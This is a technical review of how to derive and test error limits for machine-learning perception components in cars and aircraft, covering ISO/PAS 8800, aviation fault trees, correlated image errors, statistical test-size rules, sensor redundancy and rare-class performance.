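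ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals specifically with AI in production vehicles. An August 2024 draft has a clause on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design" and another on deriving safety requirements. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, lists the document's main requirements and applies them to an example. Developers must trace each safety requirement for the AI system to a requirement on the larger system, an assumption or critical scenario, or a possible cause of failure. They must justify that the requirements are sufficient, define pass and fail criteria for every test, and report any conditions in which the system falls short. None of the listed requirements specifies a metric or an error rate.

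Hawkins's example is a detector for stop signs. It begins with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no value. Taking into account the vehicle's braking distance and the number of frames it needs, he arrives at three requirements:

- The detector finds stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 m.
- It reports no stop sign in more than 99% of frames in which there is none.
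- It places signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

Hawkins then replaces all three requirements with one, an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. He says the developer must justify this threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements.

That would be difficult. If all the test signs are within 80 m, a detector that finds 90% of them with no false alarms passes the final requirement but fails the first of the original three. The mAP also doesn't limit false alarms at the vehicle's confidence threshold. Even the original limit depends heavily on later components, because at ten frames per second a 1% error rate allows a false stop sign every ten seconds. Hawkins presents the example as an illustration, and it would be stronger if it kept the three separate requirements as the pass criteria.

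In the example's simulated haze, the chosen model reached the required mAP only up to a certain density. Hawkins suggests that the developer could then renegotiate the requirements and restrict the vehicle to lighter fog, which is one useful way to respond when a detector falls short.

### Human vision as the standard

Another option is to base the requirements on human performance instead of crash rates. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that a change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the network's either. They altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness, and showed them for 0.2 seconds each to about 2,000 people, who said whether the picture contained a car.

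Hu and colleagues measured each alteration on a scale from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1, and found the point at which people's answers became significantly worse. For frost, this was 0.84. Up to that point, the network's accuracy must not fall below its accuracy on the original photographs. A second requirement is that the network's answers must stay the same, whether or not they are correct, so developers can check this requirement without labelled images.

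None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some of the failures were tiny. ResNet50, a widely used network, was 99.53% accurate on the original photographs and 99.08% accurate with added noise. Given the uncertainty in that test, it would have passed only if its accuracy had been about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals. Even a perfect score on the noisy images would not have been enough, so the failure was due more to the size of the test than to the network.

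The method gives developers a reason for testing up to a particular amount of frost or blur, which a crash rate alone doesn't provide. But it does not limit the number of dangerous errors, because a network that recognises cars equally badly in clear and frosty images would pass. It also gives every car the same weight, wherever the car is. Hu and colleagues tested only image classification. They suggest average precision as the measure for object detection, but that would bring back the problems of averaged scores.

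### Where the derivations can fail

Multiplying an error rate by the probability of a dangerous situation assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent, but they often have common causes. Salay and colleagues give the example of rain, which makes roads slippery and reduces visibility, so errors become more likely just when the vehicle needs more room to stop.

In the motorway model, this problem has a limited effect. The independence assumption implies that 19.9% of misses occur in dangerous situations. If the true share were 50%, the limit would fall from five misses per million hours to two. The share can't exceed 100%, so the limit can't fall below one. An error of up to a factor of five matters, but it is small compared with the gap between the limit and the miss rate of the detector that Oboril and colleagues tested.

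The assumption that frames are independent matters much more. Salay and colleagues use it to calculate the chance of 14 misses, but acknowledge that it is wrong for unusual cars. If a car's surface reflects laser light poorly, the detector may miss it in every frame. If all misses lasted for the whole approach, the probability of a dangerous sequence would be about 7% instead of 0.01%, and the limit on crashes would rise from one per 125 hours to more than five per hour. The true values lie somewhere between these extremes, and a single-frame miss rate is not enough to determine them.

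Another weakness is the reliance on human driving data, since an automated vehicle may drive differently. In HighD, 87% of the dangerous time comes from cars closing in on a slower vehicle that is driving at constant speed. An automated vehicle that kept larger gaps and halved this time could be allowed almost nine misses per million hours instead of five, while one that drove more aggressively would be allowed fewer. Oboril and colleagues mention this limitation. They also found that the distribution of speeds in HighD still changed noticeably with each recording they added, so the dataset may not represent even human driving on German motorways well.

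End-to-end driving models pose a more basic problem because a single network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking. If the network doesn't output a list of objects, there are no missed objects to count and no separate detector to which an error budget could be assigned. Some of these networks can also output bounding boxes, but limiting errors in those boxes would do little for safety unless the driving depended on them.

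Engineers could still set a limit one level higher, on hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues note that ISO 21448 allows validation targets at that level, so a target could state how often the vehicle may fail to brake for a stopped car. Engineers would then not have to guess how a planner would react to a miss, but testing would take more work. After retraining a separate detector, Salay and colleagues can update their safety case by measuring the miss rates again on the same recorded frames. Engineers who retrain an end-to-end model would have to measure the behaviour of the whole vehicle again.

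## Deriving model error limits from aircraft hazards

The road-vehicle standards leave developers to choose their own tolerable rate of harm, but civil aviation regulators publish a limit for each class of failure condition. Engineers can use that limit to calculate the allowable error rate for a single camera image. The result depends heavily on whether errors in successive images are independent.

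### Severity, probability and the fault tree

The process begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways an aircraft function can fail and judge the worst effect each failure could credibly have. That effect determines the failure's severity class, which sets the safety target. For large airliners, the customary limits per flight hour are one in a thousand for minor conditions, one in 100,000 for major conditions, one in ten million for hazardous conditions and one in a billion for catastrophic conditions.

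Severity also determines the development assurance level, so the same neural network can fall under different levels in different systems. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a camera system that recognises airport signs. If the system only displays the signs to pilots, engineers can assign it level D. If it feeds an autonomous control system, where a missed sign can do more damage, it may need the stricter level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft.

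Engineers then divide the safety target among the system's parts using a fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and the failures that could cause it below. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the condition, their probabilities roughly add up. If several failures must occur together, their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent. Suppose an alert is allowed to fail on at most one flight in 1,000. If it needs a camera, a detector and a display to all work, their failure probabilities together may not exceed one in 1,000. If the aircraft had two complete and independent systems, either of which could raise the alert, each could fail on one flight in 32.

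Fault trees in aviation normally leave out software errors, but Pai gives the learned detector its own entry with a probability of failure. Without that entry, the tree would set no limit on missed detections.

### From flight hours to a single sign

Pai's example is the system that warns taxiing crews of "No Entry" signs. It comes from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. The system can also brake the aircraft, but Pai analyses only the alert. The case study rates failure of the alert as minor because the alert is an extra layer of protection for crews, who should already be watching for signs and slowing down near restricted areas.

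A failure rate of one in a thousand per hour comes to about 4 in 1,000 over an average four-hour flight. The case study allows a tenth of that, 4 in 10,000, for signs that the learned component fails to detect. It assumes that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, so it halves the figure to 2 in 10,000. Pai gives this same figure per taxi operation, although after the halving it is more natural to read it as the probability of missing any one sign.

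Pai does correct the fault tree by counting a missing alert as a malfunction, along with false alerts. Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, as if the equipment had stopped working, but an alert can also be missing because the detector overlooked the sign while all the equipment was working. The correction doesn't change the numbers, but it affects which safeguards would help, because a self-test could reveal that the system has shut down but not that it has overlooked a sign.

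### From a single sign to a single image

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s. The crew needs 3 seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 m, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 m. Since the system has to detect signs from at most 85 m away, about 19 m remain for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. The detector must process about ten images per second to produce its twelve results for each sign in that time.

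A simple rule then counts the detections, in any order, and confirms the sign if there are at least six. The system therefore misses the sign if the detector misses it in seven or more of the twelve images. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives:

P(sign not confirmed) = sum for m from 7 to 12 of C(12, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(12 − m)

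C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose which m images contain the misses. For p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5, or 0.000047, and the remaining terms bring the total to 0.00005. A detector that misses the sign in 10% of images would fail to confirm 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the maximum allowed rate. At p = 0.124, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which just meets the target. Pai specifies 0.1 to leave a margin.

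The required recall is therefore only 90%, which many detectors could achieve. If the system had to decide from a single image, it would need a recall of 99.98%. Because of the voting rule, a target a hundred times stricter would raise the recall required by the formula only to 94%.

Requiring fewer detections for confirmation would allow a higher miss rate, but would also cause more false alerts. The table applies the same formula to three possible rules. The last column assumes that the detector wrongly reports a sign in 10% of images that don't contain one.

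| Detections needed, out of 12 | Highest miss rate that meets the target | Chance of a false alert per 12 images without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 12% | 0.05% |
| 7 | 8% | 0.005% |

Pai's derivation covers only scenes that contain a sign, so it sets no limit on false alarms. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. A detector that reported a sign in every image would meet all the requirements, but the crew would soon learn to ignore it.

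Dmitriev and colleagues had allowed a miss rate of 0.19, nearly twice Pai's 0.1, and required five detections for confirmation. They used a Poisson distribution, which Pai considers poorly justified. Under the binomial formula, their values give a failure probability of 4 in 10,000, twice the target. Most of the difference between the two miss rates comes from Pai's stricter confirmation rule and safety margin. The choice of distribution explains little of it, since the binomial formula would still allow 0.17 with five detections.

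Pai also turns the 0.124 into a limit on the generalisation error, which is the average error on inputs outside the network's training data. Nobody can measure this error exactly, so developers estimate it from test data. Pai calculates that they need at least 26,393 independent samples.

Another requirement limits the share of misses to 18.7%, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. This allows at most two misses in a sequence of twelve images. Even with independent images, a detector with a miss rate of exactly 10% would miss three or more in 11% of sequences. If engineers applied this limit to every sequence, they would reject detectors that meet the other requirements, so it seems more useful as a warning than as a pass criterion.

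### What depends on independent images

Like successive frames on the road, the twelve images are not really independent, because low sun, a dirty lens or a faded sign will probably affect all of them.

In the extreme case, the detector either finds the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve. The voting rule then has no effect, so with a miss rate of 10% the system fails to confirm 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target.

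A beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It gives each approach to a sign its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and then treats the images within that approach as independent. The more the miss rate varies between approaches, the stronger the correlation between images from the same approach. Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect:

| Relationship between the 12 images | Probability of not confirming a sign, at a miss rate of 10% | Compared with the target |
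|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.005% | a quarter |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 0.8% | 40 times |
| All succeed or fail together | 10% | 500 times |

With a correlation of 0.1, the detector could miss the sign in at most about 0.9% of images, instead of 12.4%, and still meet the target. These correlations are illustrative, because Pai reports no measurements from a real detector.

A few bad approaches are enough to cause such a failure. Suppose the sun is low behind the sign in 1 of every 100 approaches, and the detector then misses the sign in half the images. In the other approaches, it misses the sign in 9.5% of images. Its overall miss rate is 9.9%, so it meets Pai's requirement. But in low sun the system fails to confirm 39% of signs, and that alone raises the overall failure probability to about 0.4%, or 20 times the target.

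Pai recognises that successive images are correlated, so the binomial model's assumption of independence is false, but argues that the assumption serves only to specify the requirements. Engineers must not rely on it when they verify the finished component. They have to test the component on realistic, correlated image sequences against all ten requirements, including the original limit of 2 in 10,000 on unconfirmed signs.

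This reply works as long as engineers carry out that last test. The detector in the low-sun example would pass a test of its recall on individual images but fail a sufficiently large test on whole approaches. The limit on whole approaches therefore protects the crew, and the 10% miss rate is a design goal that helps developers reject poor detectors early. However, testing whole approaches takes much more data. Twelve images of one sign count as only one approach, and engineers would need many thousands of approaches to check a failure rate of 2 in 10,000.

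Pai goes further and argues that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction" and represent the tolerable worst case. That is true of the binomial model but not of the detector, which can satisfy the per-image requirements and still make errors much more dangerous than independent ones. Random errors do lie between perfect performance and consistent failure, as Pai says, but that doesn't make them the worst case the system has to tolerate. Vaicenavicius and colleagues were more cautious in their road-vehicle example, assuming independence only to show that a system was unsafe.

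Engineers could avoid the problem by also specifying how much the miss rate may vary between approaches, or by setting separate limits for difficult conditions such as low sun and rain. Either would be harder to test than a single average but would match the safety target better.

### Detecting other aircraft

The same problem arises in a traffic-detection system studied by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learning flight software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes the system. A camera on the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel images, and a neural network detects aeroplanes, helicopters and drones in them. A tracker combines the detections from successive images and sends a list of aircraft to the pilot or an autonomous flight computer, for example once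 per second.

Each image measures about 4,290 by 2,800 pixels, too large for the network to process at once, so software splits it into at least 54 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. At one image per second, the network examines about 194,000 tiles an hour. If it reported a non-existent aircraft in one tile out of 1,000, it would produce 194 false alarms an hour. If a false traffic alert were a minor failure condition and every false alarm reached the pilot, the network could make only one such error in 194 million tiles.

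The tracker relaxes this limit because it reports an aircraft only after confirming it over time. How much it relaxes the limit depends again on whether errors persist. Cima and colleagues note that a network sometimes fails on one particular image, where changing a single pixel might correct the error, and the next image is then no more likely than usual to cause another. But when the network is operating in conditions where it had little training data or the task is harder, several errors in a row are likely. Common tracking methods assume that errors are uncorrelated.

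Cima and colleagues want developers to guarantee that the average error in operation will not exceed the error measured during development by more than a small margin, which shrinks as the amount of data grows. They note that this guarantee covers only the average over all operating conditions and may hide poor performance in some of them, so they also recommend checking the average error in subsets of those conditions.

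The requirement also has to define which aircraft the network is supposed to find. In one of the report's pictures, a helicopter takes up one of the image's 12 million pixels. Improving the network would not help much, because the camera recorded almost no information about it. If the test set included many such aircraft, recall would be low even for a network that found every nearby one.

In a fault tree, adding a monitor that detects the network's failures and switches to a simpler, trusted system would also relax the limit. Cima and colleagues doubt that this works in general. Recognising that the network has overlooked an aircraft may be as difficult as finding the aircraft. There must also be a safe action to switch to, and stopping a taxiing aircraft on a runway isn't safe. Even a perfect monitor would reveal failures without making them less frequent. Multiplying the failure probabilities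 of the network and the monitor would also require their failures to be independent, and a monitor that uses the same camera may fail in the same conditions as the network.

### What regulators ask for

EASA's guidance requires developers to choose suitable performance metrics, test the network on independent data and quantify the limits on its error with new inputs, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. But Pai notes that the 2024 version of the guidance doesn't explain how to derive a metric, or its acceptable values, from a safety target. In an overview for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls for a "clear link" between the evidence for an AI system and the safety assessment. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they made this link, but doesn't prescribe a method.

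Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a new version of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without a human present.

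A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a more detailed standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers development from collecting data to integrating the trained network into the aircraft. Pai, a committee member, reports that parts of the sign-detection method have informed the committee's work. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, listed the standard as still under development.

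Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA, too, will initially accept learned components only below level B. A system that warns pilots about signs could therefore qualify, but one that uses those signs to steer the aircraft probably could not.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. One of the first involves a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document it uses for unusual certification questions. This account comes from Cofer, who works for Collins, so it is first-hand but not independent. The function is at level D, and the pilot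 can ignore a poor recommendation, so the case is weak evidence of how the FAA would treat a detector whose misses could cause an accident.

The FAA also objects that the SAE and EUROCAE standard concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished network. It wants developers to set requirements for six characteristics of the network and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them:

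- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data (the FAA calls this precision, in a different sense from the share of detections that are real)
- its behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

The objection has some force, because even a carefully managed process could produce the detector that fails in low sun. But the same detector would pass if the developer stated the expected error as an average over single images. To connect the expected error to the safety target, the developer would have to state it per approach to a sign.

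## How much testing a small error limit needs

The error limits that follow from hazard targets are so low that a detector whose error rate exceeds them can still complete a long test without a dangerous error. The required test length depends on the limit, how similar the recorded situations are to each other, and what engineers are willing to assume.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector makes dangerous misses at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it makes none in T hours is:

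P(no misses) = e^(−rT)

When rT equals 3, this probability is 5%. A detector that misses at a rate of r or higher therefore has at most a 5% chance of running for 3/r hours without a miss, so engineers who see no misses in that time can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r. This is called the rule of three. For 99.99% confidence, the detector must run for 9.2/r hours without a miss.

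Showing that a detector meets the motorway limit of five safety-relevant misses per million hours takes 600,000 hours of driving without a miss. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 250 days. A single miss would raise the total to about 950,000 hours. The detector must be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate were half the limit, it would complete 600,000 hours without a miss only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the limit, it would do so 74% of the time.

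Testing directly for the target behind that limit, one severe collision per million hours, would take 3 million hours. Counting misses is five times faster, but someone has to find them by labelling recordings or comparing them with data from better sensors, whereas a crash is hard to overlook. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, estimated the cost of labelling. They assumed that human drivers in Germany cause one fatal accident per 250 million km, that automated cars should be ten times safer, and that perception should account for at most half of the remaining risk. Even if engineers label only one frame per 10 m, the test needs 1.5 trillion frames. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic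 output in 2019.

### When the test does contain errors

Detectors often miss objects in single images, so a test of single images needs a different calculation. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > t) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nt²)

Here n is the number of independent samples and t is the tolerance. Pai's detector for "No Entry" signs may miss a sign in at most 10% of test images, while the true miss rate may be up to 12.4%. Pai sets the tolerance at half the difference, 0.012, and accepts a probability of 0.001 that the measurement is further off than that. Solving for n gives:

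n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 samples

This number is pessimistic because the inequality holds for any error rate. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would reduce the requirement to about 6,800 at a miss rate of 10%.

Hoeffding's inequality is of little use for rare errors. Pai's system is allowed to leave at most 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed. Measuring that rate to within 1 in 10,000 with this inequality would take 380 million approaches to a sign, at the same failure probability of 0.001. If the system confirmed every sign, about 35,000 approaches would be enough to show with 99.9% confidence that it meets the limit.

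### Why neighbouring frames count for less

Both calculations require independent samples, but successive video frames look so alike that a second frame adds little information.

The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise estimate. For n frames in groups of m, such as the twelve images of one approach to a sign, it is:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × correlation within a group]

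If the results for the twelve images from one approach have a correlation of 0.1, the images provide as much information as 5.7 independent ones. Getting the equivalent of Pai's 26,393 samples would then take roughly 4,600 approaches. It would take only 2,200 if the images were independent, and 26,393 if all twelve always succeeded or failed together.

Engineers can estimate the correlation from the test data. They calculate the miss rate for each approach and measure how much it varies between approaches. Dividing this variance by the variance expected from independent images gives the denominator of the formula. They can also draw whole drives at random from the test data, with replacement, and measure how much the overall miss rate changes between draws. Drawing single frames instead would make the result look far more certain than it is.

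Frames from a continuous drive don't fall into obvious groups. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames less than 1 m apart are highly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 m. At 100 km/h and 30 frames per second, keeping one frame per 10 m means discarding ten out of every eleven frames. They describe this spacing as ad hoc, and it is probably too short for some errors. Low sun or a dirty lens can affect many kilometres of driving, so a whole drive may count as little more than one sample of the errors they cause.

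### Two channels instead of one

If two detectors each miss 1 object in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 objects to show that one detector meets its limit, but 3 million to show the joint rate directly.

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, bases its testing strategy on this calculation. Its system has two channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, and each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. Many other systems merge the sensor data first and build a single model, so engineers can only test the combination. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, testing a merged system requires hundreds of millions of hours of data for every software update, while testing separate channels requires tens of thousands. These figures fit the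 rule of three. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, so testing one channel takes 30,000 hours and testing the combination directly takes 300 million.

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use a similar calculation to explain the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In their simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The probability that two or more sensors miss the pedestrian, and the car therefore fails to brake, is then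 1.1 in 100,000. If engineers recorded only whether the car braked, they would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

When either of two channels can trigger braking, their false alarms add up. If each channel reports a non-existent obstacle in 1 of 1,000 situations, the car brakes needlessly in about 2 of 1,000. Two-out-of-three voting avoids this because no single channel can cause or prevent braking.

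### Shared misses

The reduction in testing depends on the channels failing independently. If the first channel misses 0.1% of objects and the second misses 1% of those, both miss 1 object in 100,000. That is ten times the rate for independent channels that each miss 0.1%, even though the second channel still catches 99% of the first one's misses.

Mobileye's theory allows for some dependence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) requires only that the joint miss rate be at most c times the product of the separate rates, for some constant c. In the example above, c is 10. A small c would preserve most of the savings in testing, but engineers have to show that c is small.

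Doing so with test data alone takes as much data as the test they wanted to avoid. To show that the channels share at most 1% of misses, they need 300 objects that the first channel missed and the second found. At one miss per 1,000 objects, collecting those takes 300,000 objects, the same number needed to test directly for a joint rate of 1 in 100,000. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the statistics of correlation coefficients. In the BMW example, even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian, the 1,000 encounters alone would rule out only joint miss rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is about 270 times the calculated failure rate. Werling and colleagues assume independence only "in this first analysis", and their full method includes a separate step for dependent performance.

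The case for independence therefore rests mainly on physics. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that direct sunlight can blind a camera while radar continues to measure distances. But the same paper describes faults that affect several sensors at once. A calibration error shifts objects relative to one another while every sensor appears to work normally, and a software fault may freeze or delay data before the system combines it. Lidar and radar also help more with finding an obstacle than with recognising it. Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, considers different kinds of sensors less useful as backups for tasks such as deciding whether an object is a plastic bag or a person.

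Lala estimates that matching human drivers would allow about one miss per 10 to 100 million critical decisions, while developers consider a miss rate of 0.01% to 0.1% excellent. Two independent channels that each miss 0.01% of the time would together miss one in 100 million decisions, which meets the stricter end of Lala's range. If their errors had a correlation of 0.01, they would together miss about one in a million, which is too many even for the looser end.

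Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of neural networks that classify small images. Two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.58, while a different architecture made almost no difference. With separate data, each network was wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 1.1% of the images, but with a correlation of 0.58, the figure is about 6.5%. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse.

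Gottschalk and colleagues also imitated different sensors by showing networks the same three-dimensional digit from up to five directions. This reduced the correlation more, but still not enough to give the reduction in testing that independence would allow. These are toy problems, and they caution that the results do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from each other much more than two views of a digit do. Mobileye's published safety methodology multiplies the miss probabilities of its two channels but gives no measurement of how often both miss the same object.

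### Replacing data with assumptions

Engineers can also split the test in two, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues do for their car that brakes for stationary obstacles. Road statistics establish the obstacle rate, and a perception test establishes the probability of a dangerous distance error. If each is established with 97.5% confidence, the limit on collisions holds with at least 95% confidence. Showing that the error probability is below 0.001 then takes about 3,700 obstacles. At one obstacle per 100 km, meeting that many would take 370,000 km of driving, more than the 300,000 km a direct test for collisions requires. The method saves driving only if engineers place obstacles on a test track or reuse recordings, and those obstacles must be as hard to detect as the ones on real roads.

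Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. When failures are rare, the choice of prior can decide the outcome. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method uses whichever prior fits them and gives the least favourable result. After n miles without a failure:

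confidence = a × e^(−gn) / [a × e^(−gn) + (1 − a) × e^(−rn)]

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the test must rule out the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the developer's goal is a rate a hundred times lower. For 95% confidence, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident before the test that the vehicle meets the developer's goal, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

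The 69 million miles only have to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. An assessor who started at 95% would need no miles. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from whatever justified the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Justifying 90% confidence in a learned detector alone would be much harder. The method also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others.

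A single failure can undo the advantage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides when to override the planner. If the assessor assumes only that the monitor's total error rate cannot be zero, the least favourable prior includes the possibility that a good monitor never raises false alarms. Under that prior, one false alarm would prove that this monitor is not a good one, and no number of later successes would restore the assessor's confidence. If the log recorded the failure without its type, a finite number of successes would seem enough under the same assumptions, so the monitor would look safer because the log was less detailed. Assuming a minimum rate for both misses and false alarms avoids the problem, but the assessor needs evidence for each minimum.

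Importance sampling uses simulation to produce rare failures more often, then corrects for their true frequency. Suppose dense fog occurs on 1 in 10,000 drives, and a detector misses an obstacle on 5% of foggy drives and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 5 per million drives, so engineers would need to simulate 20 million ordinary drives to see 100 failures. If half of the simulated drives are foggy, 4,000 are enough. Each failure then counts as 0.0002 of a failure, because the simulation made fog 5,000 times as common. The estimate is reliable only if engineers know how often fog really occurs and the detector fails as often in simulated fog as in real fog. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) considers real-world tests essential because it is difficult to simulate how sensors interact with their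 surroundings.

Subjective logic combines incomplete evidence while keeping the uncertainty explicit. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In the usual formula, 98 correct detections and no misses give a belief of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02. Pai reports that Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) used this approach to judge whether a learned component meets its safety requirements. Engineers can use it to track uncertainty through a safety argument, but it doesn't reduce the number of observations needed to show that an error is rare. The result also depends on the starting probability chosen for the uncertain part and on the assumption that the observations are independent.

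### New software and new surroundings

Test results apply only to the version tested, and engineers cannot repeat millions of miles of driving after every update. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* points out that separate channels need less retesting. But if an update trains both channels on the same new labels, it may introduce shared errors, and earlier evidence that their errors are independent would no longer apply.

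If engineers compare 100 versions of a detector on the same test set and want Pai's guarantee to hold for all of them, they need about 42,400 independent samples instead of 26,393. This assumes that they chose the versions before seeing any results. If they use the errors from each test to design the next version, the detector may gradually fit the test set, which would make its measured miss rate too low.

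Zhao and colleagues calculate how far old mileage supports a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The further miles needed for the new version depend on the assessor's confidence that it is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality |
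|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch. The old version began with 90% confidence that it met the developer's goal, while the new one has only an 80% chance of being at least as good as the old one. An assessor who could justify 90% confidence that the new version meets the goal would need fewer miles by starting from scratch.

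The same table applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to another city. Pai also notes that a detector's miss rate can drift as its surroundings change, so engineers must state how long they expect conditions to remain stable. If only the mix of known conditions changes, as when a fleet drives more at night, they can reweight the old miss rates. Reweighting requires enough recordings of each condition, and it gives no miss rate for a kind of vehicle or road layout absent from the old data.

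## Rare objects and conditions in recorded test data

Even a large test set may contain very few of some kinds of road user, so the overall score hardly changes if a detector stops finding them. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 50 use wheelchairs, and a detector finds 95% of each group. After an update, it finds only 50% of the wheelchair users. Overall recall falls by 0.225 percentage points (50 × 0.45 / 10,000), from 95% to about 94.8%. Testing the old version on another random sample of 10,000 pedestrians could easily change recall by that much. If the update also helped the detector find 23 more of the other 9,950 pedestrians, overall recall would rise slightly.

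Engineers can look for poor performance on rare objects and conditions by scoring slices of the test data separately. A slice is a subset with a shared property, such as recordings of children at night. The labels affect how easy this is. For example, a dataset may label wheelchair users separately, label them only as pedestrians, or not label them at all.

### Rare classes with their own label

In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023, since updated with detectors from 2026), Ma, Peri and colleagues retrained existing detectors on 18 finer nuScenes classes instead of the benchmark's ten. The data are long-tailed, meaning a few classes make up most of the objects. The most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the least common. The researchers call a class common if it has more than 50,000 labels and rare if it has fewer than 5,000. The rare classes are children,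 police officers, strollers, debris, emergency vehicles and personal mobility devices.

| Detector | mAP, all 18 classes | mAP, common classes | mAP, rare classes | AP, adults | AP, children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 39.2 | 76.4 | 3.5 | 86.3 | 0.1 |
| CMT (lidar and cameras) | 44.4 | 79.9 | 4.8 | 87.7 | 4.7 |
| MMLF (lidar and cameras) | 57.0 | 80.7 | 29.2 | 89.2 | 32.1 |

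The three detectors score within five points of each other on common classes, but on rare classes MMLF, Ma and colleagues' own method, scores several times higher than the other two. Newer detectors can still do poorly on rare classes. CCF, published in 2026, scores 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones.

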